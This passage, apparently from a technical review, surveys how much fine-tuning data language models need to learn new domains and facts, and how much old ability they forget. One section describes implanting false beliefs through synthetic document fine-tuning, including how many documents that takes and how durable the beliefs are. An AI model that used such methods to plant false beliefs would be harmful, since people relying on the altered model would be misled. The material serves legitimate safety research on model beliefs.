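| English Wikipedia | 0.02 | 1.4% | 2⁵⁰-fold | 9% |
| Web pages | 0.01 | 0.7% | 2¹⁰⁰-fold | 9% |

Bethune and colleagues give the exponents to only two decimal places, so the figures in the last two rows are rough. In practice, no amount of fine-tuning data would halve the loss on web pages.

The differences come mostly from what the model has already read. The largest model had seen 100 billion tokens of web text, and another 30 million tokens of similar text add only 0.03% to that, so the argument from size is nearly right in this case. But a program wrote the mathematics problems in a rigid format that is rare on the web, so even the first few million tokens contain a lot that the model could not predict. The format may also make the problems easy to learn, which would raise the exponent for a reason unrelated to novelty. It also isn't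 always easy to judge how much a dataset differs from web text, since abstracts of medical papers have the same exponent as ordinary web pages.

In the last column of the table, the effect of model size can't be separated from that of pretraining, because each larger model also had proportionally more pretraining text. Still, on any given fine-tuning set, the models with the most pretraining reached the lowest loss in every domain, although the new data made up the smallest share of their training.

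### Facts the model doesn't know

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a text depend on vocabulary and phrasing. A single fact affects only a few of them, so a model can get good at predicting a domain's text without learning many of its facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S model thousands of short questions, such as who founded a certain organisation. They asked each question many times, with ten different prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

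The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly. Even a small dataset can therefore teach new facts if training goes on long enough.

This had a cost. The held-out questions didn't overlap with the training set, so a correct answer had to come from what the model already knew. Across all the runs, accuracy on them was close to

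36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and learned),

in percentage points. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score 36.4%. The extreme case was a model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, it scored only 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the best point. The length of training wasn't enough to cause this, because 50 passes over moderately well-known facts did almost no damage.

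*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers an explanation for the slow learning. As soon as a model learns facts about some people, it also starts making confident wrong guesses about people it has never read about. Fine-tuning on those new people must first undo the wrong guesses, and the model's recall of the old facts gets worse in the meantime. Mixing in examples of old facts only partly prevented this. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work also found that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, so the model may be giving them in response to the wrong questions.

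The news-event experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, described earlier, showed that a model can learn recent facts from direct questions and answers well enough to combine some of them with others. But in both experiments, the training set presented each fact in very few forms, which is probably an inefficient way to teach it.

### How many exposures, and how much room

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted exposures by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A program chose the values at random, so their information content is known exactly. For example, there are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

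After seeing each fact 1,000 times, mostly in different wordings, a model could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in a form it could use to answer questions. That figure hardly depended on the model's size or design. After 100 exposures to each fact, a model could store about 1 bit per parameter.

These counts apply to models filled to capacity. A model can learn one new fact in far fewer than 1,000 exposures, as the PaLM model did when it learned its unknown facts in 50 passes or fewer. The counts do suggest that a model will store facts poorly when they appear only a few times in its training set. Useless text in the training set can make this worse. When seven-eighths of the training tokens carried no useful knowledge, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Developers can reduce this problem in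 a fine-tuning set by leaving out the useless text.

Other estimates of capacity differ, partly because they measure different things. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which models can only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for small models that had to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from a review of earlier measurements.

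Even by the low estimates, a large model has plenty of room for a small dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, enough for nearly 300 million of the invented biographies. A thousand new ones would take up about one part in 300,000 of that capacity.

Pretraining may not reduce how much new data a model can memorize, although the evidence comes from very small models. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned it on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits of the random sequences per parameter, about the same as Morris and colleagues had found in comparable training from scratch. The measurement doesn't show how much of the Wikipedia text the model lost in the process.

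LoRA adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same study, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per added weight. They stored slightly more on a frozen network with random weights than on the pretrained one, once Tan and colleagues let training rescale the network's outputs. The pretrained model began with strong predictions about the next token, which are usually wrong for random text, and training may have had to undo these before it could store anything. Pretraining did reduce capacity, but by only 2% to 7% for most of the adapters.

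Adapters do fill up, because they are much smaller than the model. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter's capacity for new facts is limited and rises with its rank. It also finds that low-rank adapters can store more per weight, whereas Tan and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because of the amount of data used. A large adapter that isn't full will appear to store little per weight, but Tan and colleagues gave their adapters far more data than they could hold.

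### Implanting a belief

A model can repeat a fact when asked about it directly but fail to use it elsewhere. To test whether a model has learned a fact more deeply than that, researchers have implanted false facts, which it can't have picked up in pretraining. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the false fact as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

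In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught language models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, 24 false facts. For each fact, they normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. When they tried fewer documents, the model usually began to treat the fact as true at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is a lot of text for one fact, but at most one two-millionth of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set.

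After training on the full set, the models held some of the beliefs deeply. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested it with tasks that never mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the facts, the models used what they had learned in tasks like these. They also kept these beliefs when told that they had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference.

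The plausibility of a fact strongly affected how well a model learned it. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage containing it. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of the variation in how well facts were learned from the probability that the model gave the false answer before training, with r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. The simple sequential learner described earlier needed only modestly more steps to overcome a low starting probability, but some of the implausible facts remained fragile even after training on 40,000 documents.

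More documents helped partly because they were varied. When the researchers still used 40,000 documents but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did just as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks where the fact applied indirectly. For plausible facts, they could use far fewer documents, repeating them to keep the number of training steps the same. But for one implausible fact, doing this with 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made hardly any difference.

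*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes similar experience. Its researchers get good results with about 9,600 longer documents, or 20.5 million tokens, per run. Their main difficulty is that a model often recalls the implanted information when asked but doesn't act on it during a task. They had more success when the documents resembled the task. For a test where the model has to rewrite a program, for instance, they suggest documents about how regulations affect that kind of programming, because documents about the regulations in general might have no effect. The amount of data needed to teach a fact therefore depends on how different the training text is from the task where the model has to apply it.

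In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for a way to avoid training a new model for every fact, which took 10,000 documents each time in their experiments. They fine-tuned one model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt before each document. They then used that place for facts the model had never seen, and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

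Most of the gain came from the first hundred facts, and using 10,000 added only 21 points. This looks more like elicitation than learning facts, since the prompt supplies each new fact and training only has to teach the model to rely on it. The resulting beliefs were also shallower, giving way under challenge more often than beliefs from thousands of documents about a single fact. But the model remained better at telling real places and things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact had damaged.

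### The information bound

Whatever the method, a dataset can't supply more information about a new subject than it contains. The fine-tuned weights are the result of a calculation whose inputs are the pretrained weights θ₀, the dataset and some random choices. No such calculation can produce information about a fact that is in none of its inputs. On average, then,

new information in the weights ≤ H(dataset | θ₀) ≤ T · L₀ / ln 2 bits,

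where H is the entropy of the dataset for someone who already has the pretrained model, T is the number of tokens, and L₀ is the pretrained model's average loss on them in nats. The last expression is the compressed length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to measure training data. A thousand news reports of 500 tokens each, at 2 nats per token, come to about 1.4 million bits, or 180 kilobytes. Much of that is wording, so the facts themselves amount to less.

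Pretraining affects this bound only through L₀, because the model can learn little from text it already predicts well. The number of pretraining tokens doesn't appear in the bound. The model's capacity sets a second limit, but for a 7-billion-parameter model that limit is about ten thousand times higher than the one from the news reports.

Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences that each carry exactly 704 bits. A small adapter on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, so the amount of data was the limit. A different adapter with 197,000 weights stored between 620,000 and 653,000 bits whether its training set carried 1.4 million bits or four times as many, so the adapter's capacity was the limit.

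Real training usually falls far short of the bound. A 600-token description of a false fact contains about 1,700 bits at 2 nats per token. Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens to implant such a description thoroughly, which is 29 million bits even at 1 nat per token. The model doesn't need that many bits to store the fact, but the extra text presents it in many settings, which seems to make the model apply it widely. Better training methods might need much less text.

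The bound also does not limit how much behaviour can change. One bit is enough to choose between two characters the model can already imitate, and that choice may affect every answer it gives. The bound does not limit skills that a model can develop by practising on problems it generates itself, either.

The bound is tighter for reinforcement learning. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the mark conveys at most one bit, whereas a written example can convey information with every token. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they planted two-digit secrets in the data, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because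 the model hardly ever guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer the model sometimes gives, but it is a very poor way to teach an arbitrary fact.

### Getting more from the same data

Developers can reduce the amount of new data they need by mixing in old data, which is called replay. They usually use replay to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also help a model learn the new material. They trained models with 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens, only 4 million of which came from the new domain. In some runs, they mixed general web text into fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

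To match the loss reached with the best amount of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Code gained least and tolerated the least replay, perhaps because the web text had been filtered to exclude it.

Adding more of the old data did not make learning worse, as it should have if the two datasets simply competed for influence. Bethune and colleagues suggest that pretraining text keeps a model from memorising a small dataset too quickly and helps it learn features that carry over to unseen text. In their experiments, replay barely changed the loss on the new domain. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since Bethune and colleagues replayed at most 5%. Large savings in data also correspond to small changes in loss when the exponent β is low. For arXiv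 papers, where β = 0.10, 1.49 times as much data lowers the reducible loss by only 4%.

Kotha and Liang also tried replay on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Replay raised the success rate in web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Basque makes up about 0.035% of one large web collection. These gains are modest, but replay requires only extra computation.

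The learning rate had a larger effect. Developers normally reduce it almost to zero by the end of pretraining, then raise it again for fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang instead kept it steady until near the end of a single run, and introduced the new data as it fell. Without any replay, this matched ordinary fine-tuning on 2.8 times as much new data for instructions, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code. Also mixing some of the new data into pretraining did better in two of the three domains. The amount of data a model needs therefore depends partly on how developers train it. Someone who adapts a finished model usually can't use this schedule, because few developers release the version from before the learning rate fell.

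The amount of data needed for fine-tuning varies widely between tasks. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using 50 to 5,000 examples. On some tasks, 50 examples brought most of the possible improvement. On others, the model hardly improved until it had seen hundreds or thousands. The model's score on a task before fine-tuning poorly predicted how much data the task would need.

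Je and Raffel got a better prediction from gradients. They found the examples on which the model was least confident, labelled 32 of them, and calculated the direction in which each would move the weights. The more similar the directions are, the less the examples' effects cancel out, and the fewer examples the task should need. The typical similarity between pairs of examples predicted a task's data efficiency, measured from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.086. To reach 70% of human-level performance, a developer using this method would label about 219 more examples than needed on average, compared with 3,860 for a developer who labelled all 5,000 at the start.

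Average agreement between the gradients also fell, from 0.21 before fine-tuning to 0.11 after 50 examples. The model apparently first learns what the whole task has in common, and what remains is more specific to each example. This may be why the method does badly on two broad tests of knowledge, MMLU and the medical exam MedMCQA, where the model was still below about 75% of human-level performance after 10,000 examples. Their questions draw on thousands of separate facts, and learning one does little to help with the next.

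## How much old ability a small dataset destroys

A small dataset can make a model worse at things it could already do. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that when small neural networks learned new material, they became much worse at material learned earlier. They called this "catastrophic interference". Researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting, and plan for it even when the new dataset is tiny. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models on ten sentence templates built around an invented verb, "blorked". Citing McCloskey and Cohen, the researchers added a penalty for predictions that differed from the original model's.

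Forgetting is the strongest evidence against the argument from size. Improvement after a thousand examples is weaker evidence because the examples may only have brought out an ability the model already had, which can't explain a loss. If every pretraining token kept its share of influence, a few million new tokens could hardly make a model worse at predicting a kind of text that made up billions of its pretraining tokens. In practice they can. Some of the lost ability may be hidden instead of erased, but we wouldn't expect either if the argument from size were right.

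### A formula for the damage

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting in the same 1,500 runs that they used to study learning on new domains. They recorded each model's loss on held-out pretraining text before fine-tuning, L₀, and again at the point where the model did best on the new domain. The second loss followed

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E.

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into fine-tuning. The constants are fitted to each domain, and α and β differ from the exponents in the law for learning. The formula's predictions were off by 0.49% on average.

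For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. Take the smallest model, with 41 million parameters, and fine-tune it on 30 million tokens without replay. D^β is then about 175 and N^α about 430,000, so the loss on pretraining text rises by

1,523 × 175 / 430,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 nats.

After a rise of that size, the model typically assigns the correct next token about half the probability it did before. The new text was 1/170 the size of the text used in pretraining. For the largest model, with 1.27 billion parameters, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.11 nats, which lowers the typical probability by about a tenth.

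A dataset one hundredth the size does less damage, but the variable part of the formula falls only by a factor of 100^0.30, or about four, from 0.62 to 0.16 nats in the smallest model. Replay at 1%, or one token of old text for every 99 new ones, has almost exactly the same effect, because (1 + 544 × 0.01)^0.74 is also about four.

The constant E has little to do with the new text. Bethune and colleagues point out that raising the learning rate again for fine-tuning would undo some of the benefit of pretraining even if training continued on pretraining text. In the largest model, E accounts for more than half of the 0.11 nats.

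The damage also depends on how unusual the new text is. The figures below come from putting other domains' constants into the formula. Since the published exponents have only two decimal places, the variable part could be off by as much as a fifth.

| 30 million tokens of | Rise in loss, 41 million parameters | The same with 1% replay | Rise in loss, 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics problems | 1.8 nats | 0.12 nats | 0.20 nats |
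| arXiv papers | 0.68 nats | 0.22 nats | 0.11 nats |
| English Wikipedia | 0.17 nats | 0.11 nats | 0.07 nats |

The mathematics problems damage the small model ten times as much as Wikipedia does. They were also the domain where extra data helped learning most. The size ratio is the same in all three rows, so it can't explain the difference in damage.

### Why the formula can't isolate the size ratio

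As in the law for learning, N stands for both the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text, which rose together. Either might explain why the larger models forgot less. Bethune and colleagues chose this design because developers usually train only one model of each size, and because training a model for every combination of size and pretraining length would have cost too much.

The formula shows that the ratio alone is not enough to determine forgetting. The assumption most favourable to the argument from size is that all the protection in larger models came from their extra pretraining text. Under that assumption, the variable part of forgetting for arXiv papers would grow as the 0.30 power of the new data and shrink as the 0.74 power of the old. These exponents would be equal if only the ratio mattered. Instead, doubling both datasets leaves the ratio unchanged but cuts the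 variable part by about 26%. The exponent for N is larger than the exponent for D in all twelve domains.

D is also ambiguous, because a larger dataset takes more gradient steps to reach the point of measurement. Some of the harm the formula attributes to extra tokens may come from the extra steps.

### How replay protects a model

With replay, the loss that training reduces becomes

(1 − p) · (loss on the new text) + p · (loss on pretraining text).

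Replay restores the pretraining term that the elasticity theorem requires, but the term's strength depends on the developer's choice of p, not on the size of the original pretraining set. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs with 1% replay, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps. By then it had seen about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text, at most 1/8,500 of what any of the models had read before.

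Replayed pretraining text must be varied enough for the length of the run. Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of this text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens while fine-tuning their smallest model on arXiv papers. A very small supply was enough when the fine-tuning set was small. With a large fine-tuning set, the run lasted longer and repeated the same passages many times. The model began to memorise them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

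### Replay without the original data

Most people who fine-tune a model can't get its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that text generated by the model itself works as a substitute. Before fine-tuning, they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. They then fine-tuned on the new data while penalising any change in the model's predictions on the sampled text:

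total loss = loss on the new text + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p).

Here p₀ and p are the output probabilities of the frozen model and the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln p₀(x) − ln p(x) over texts x drawn from the frozen model. Training can't change the first term, so lowering the divergence is the same as lowering the ordinary loss on those texts. The two methods give the same gradient on average, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while the ordinary loss uses only the sampled token.

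Marek and colleagues trained a model with two million parameters on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one, but it forgot nothing when the training data also included examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself.

They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but raised its loss on the web text. The KL penalty nearly eliminated that rise, and it worked as well when computed on text the model had generated as on the real pretraining data. The generated text came entirely from the model's own weights, so the protection can't have depended on new information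 from the pretraining data during fine-tuning.

An instruction-tuned model normally responds to a user's request, so it is less obvious how to make it generate text like its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a billion-parameter model from Meta, only the marker that begins a document. It produced text such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost entirely prevented forgetting, whether they applied it to the model's own text or to the Olmo 3 pretraining data. Training on the Olmo data with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model had a second unfamiliar body of text to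 learn. Keeping the old predictions fixed therefore seems to matter more than training on text that resembles the pretraining data.

### Learning rate against number of steps

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduces forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million parameters until their loss on English reached 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models fine-tuned at higher rates had forgotten more English. A high learning rate during pretraining, however, reduced later forgetting.

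Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. Below that point, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the target without protecting the old language any better. A long run of small steps can still do less harm than a short run of large ones, so neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens is a reliable guide to the damage. With replay, the models could use a high learning rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner without the usual forgetting, which is probably replay's main attraction for anyone short of computing time.

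### The limit set by spare capacity

Replay works only if one set of weights can fit both the old text and the new. A model can store just a few bits per parameter, and Marek and colleagues argue that a small model trained for long enough has little capacity left. They compared a six-million-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, with one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. With the KL penalty, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish and kept its English, while the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish under a strong penalty, even after 100 passes through the data, and reached it under a weak penalty only with severe forgetting.

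This comparison separates the number of parameters from the amount of pretraining text, which Bethune and colleagues had to vary together. The two models have the same number of parameters, but one was pretrained on more than 800 times as much text. For any given amount of Spanish, its ratio of fine-tuning data to pretraining data is therefore more than 800 times smaller. By the argument from size, this model should be much harder to damage, but it forgot more than the other one.

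Marek and colleagues support the capacity explanation with another experiment. They pretrained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Because the models trained on both languages together, this suggests that the problem is limited capacity rather than learning in sequence. They also found that among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

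The spare-capacity explanation is still uncertain. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring stored information directly, and most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) investigates the training process, rather than a lack of capacity, as the cause. Commercial models probably lie between the two extremes: Olmo 3 7B had about 850 pretraining tokens per parameter and SmolLM3 about 3,700.

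### Forgetting in released models

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models question by question. It covers nearly 30 before-and-after pairs, each spanning a stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before that stage but not after.

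Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some apparent forgetting is a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate this share as

(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after, and subtract it. Suppose that a model scores 80% both times on four-option questions, but 10% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The average shows no change. The corrected figure for forgetting is 10% minus 1.3%, or 8.7%.

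Four of the tested models started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they are easy to compare. One was trained on an updated version of the 1,000 worked solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues selected, and the other three on much larger datasets.

| Further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Questions forgotten | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (1,000 solutions) | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3 (large, broad mix) | 8.4% | 9.7% |
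| OpenThinker (large, broad mix) | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (large, mostly code) | 17.7% | 6.7% |

The original model could answer about 62% of the questions, after the same correction for guessing. Training on 1,000 solutions therefore made it forget the answers to roughly an eighth of the questions it could originally answer, although its average score went up. The much larger OpenThinker3 dataset caused hardly any more forgetting, while the code dataset caused more than twice as much. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained forgetting after large-scale training, but a broad mix of subjects seemed to reduce it.

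Some of the smaller figures may be noise, because the models' words were sampled partly at random and an answer can change without any training. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that was barely altered by its further training, "forgot" 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Chance alone could be expected to produce roughly that much change, though a weaker model would probably be less consistent.

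The worst case was OpenMath2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a large set of mathematics problems. It forgot 28.8% of all the questions, which was more than half of those it had answered correctly before that training. In most other cases, forgetting was below 15%, much less than earlier research had led Harmon and colleagues to expect. Some of the forgetting they measured was a failure to follow instructions. For example, some of the models trained on code put their answers inside a program, or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter.

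Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters and likewise found that forgetting affected robustness and default behaviour as well as knowledge. Training on instructions caused the largest changes. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, caused smaller changes and could partly restore lost abilities, but no remedy worked for every model.

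Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's did not reliably help either. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, it slightly improved the first OpenThinker model, whose weights had moved by only 1.8% of their original size, but damaged a code model whose weights had moved by 87%. Hugging Face used averaging to recover SmolLM3's ability with long documents, but this may have worked only because that model's weights had also moved very little.

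### Whether larger models forget less

Pretraining offers some protection against forgetting. According to Harmon and colleagues, McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that it eliminated catastrophic interference in the networks of the time. The evidence on whether greater scale gives more protection is mixed. In 2022 Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found that pretrained image models forgot less as they grew to about 100 million parameters, with similar trends in language. In 2023 Luo and colleagues found that forgetting got worse with size in language models of one to seven billion parameters.

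Both could be right about what they measured, because a larger model usually starts with higher scores and so can lose more points while keeping a larger share of its original ability. Harmon and colleagues' figures allow a comparison of shares because they include the most that each model could have forgotten. When Qwen's developers turned their three-billion-parameter base model into an assistant, it forgot 8.5% of the questions out of a possible 50.2%, or about a sixth. The 32-billion-parameter version forgot 6.7% out of 72.3%, or less than a tenth. After training on s1.1's thousand solutions, the share forgotten was an eighth at seven billion parameters and a nineteenth at 32 billion.

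The trend doesn't hold for every kind of ability. In what Harmon and colleagues call knowledge, which includes miscellaneous facts, the Qwen assistants forgot 6.8% at three billion parameters, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. Researchers who tested mainly such questions could easily conclude that larger models forget more. The trend was also absent when the models had continued pretraining on code, which caused about the same amount of forgetting at all four sizes.

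Most of the newer evidence, including the results from Bethune and colleagues and from Marek and colleagues, therefore favours larger models. But these comparisons often don't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining length. If the models in a family were pretrained on similar amounts of text, the larger ones have fewer tokens per parameter and more spare capacity, which could explain much of their advantage.

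### Whether LoRA forgets less

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, which might help preserve old abilities, but two studies differ on whether it forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, concluded that it does. In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

That result shows that LoRA doesn't guarantee less forgetting, but not that it is usually worse. It comes from one 205-million-parameter model, and Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting because, as in the linear model, limiting the directions in which the weights can move doesn't limit how far they move. LoRA's loss also has no term that rewards keeping the old predictions. A fair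 test would tune each method separately and compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own outputs rather than on text written by someone else. The one-weight model gives a reason to expect this difference. Its steps shrink as an output becomes more probable, and a model already assigns high probability to most of its own outputs, so training on them requires fewer large corrections.

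Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this account. They suspected that earlier comparisons had used supervised fine-tuning with settings that favoured the new task and ignored the old ones. To check, they repeated an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learns to choose software tools. Reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points, about one question in a test of 97, but preserved 9.27 points of performance on older abilities.

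They also repeated a comparison with reinforcement learning in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the knowledge test MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting. In a third experiment, a model learned chemistry and then tool use. One choice of settings for the tool-use training erased much of the chemistry, while a gentler choice preserved it.

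Joshi and colleagues mainly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method that uses the same examples. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer to a question. A second copy of the model, which has the example answer in its prompt, supplies target probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the model towards them. Joshi and colleagues tried many settings for both methods and chose those with the best overall score, adding gains in the new ability and subtracting losses in old ones. They measured the losses across nine kinds of ability.

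| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Supervised | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| | Self-distillation | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 points | 2.7 points |
| | Self-distillation | 28.5 points | 2.1 points |
| US bar exam questions | Supervised | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| | Self-distillation | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

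The two methods are close on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. On that task, a developer willing to accept a loss of no more than three points would gain 18.5 points with self-distillation, compared with 7.3 with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, although supervised fine-tuning can often avoid it too. However, self-distillation isn't reinforcement learning, and the direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from far fewer comparisons.

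Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both kinds of training and reported the results together. Reinforcement learning can cause considerable forgetting, as it did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which forgot 21.4% of the questions, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Intellect-2, also trained with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also learned almost nothing.

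Joshi and colleagues fixed the amount of fine-tuning data for each task, using the same examples for two passes in every run. Forgetting still ranged from almost none to more than 12 points, sometimes with nearly the same gain on the new task. When they chose the settings for chemistry by the new task alone, supervised fine-tuning gained 2.2 more points on that task and lost 7.1 more on old abilities. Repeating the experiments on a model with 14 billion parameters gave similar results.

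Joshi and colleagues looked for a measurement that would reveal the damage during training. Neither the loss on the new task nor the total distance the weights moved distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones, so the direction of the movement probably matters a good deal. Smaller batches, which meant more gradient steps, did not increase forgetting as long as the learning rate was low. Most of the drops in score were on tests where the model had to write something, such as code, worked mathematics or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable, so the models may have kept much of what they knew but become worse at turning it into a usable answer.

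## Inside the network: is the old behaviour erased or hidden?

When a model stops giving a correct answer, it may have lost the answer or only stopped producing it. We can't tell which from its output, because the model gives only the answer with the highest score. Suppose the correct answer is "Boston", and the final layer gives it a score of 8 and "Nairobi" a score of 6. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, makes Boston e² ≈ 7 times as likely. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the score of every African city, the model answers "Nairobi" and makes similar mistakes on thousands of other questions. Yet it still ranks Boston above Chicago and Denver, and subtracting 3 from the same scores would restore all the right answers.

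Researchers can look for an ability that has disappeared from a model's outputs in three ways. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the old answer from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may no longer use it. Researchers can also try to recover the behaviour with a different prompt or a little retraining, though retraining needs a control because it might teach the ability afresh. They can get the most direct evidence of what suppressed the behaviour by undoing part of the change in the weights and checking whether the behaviour returns.

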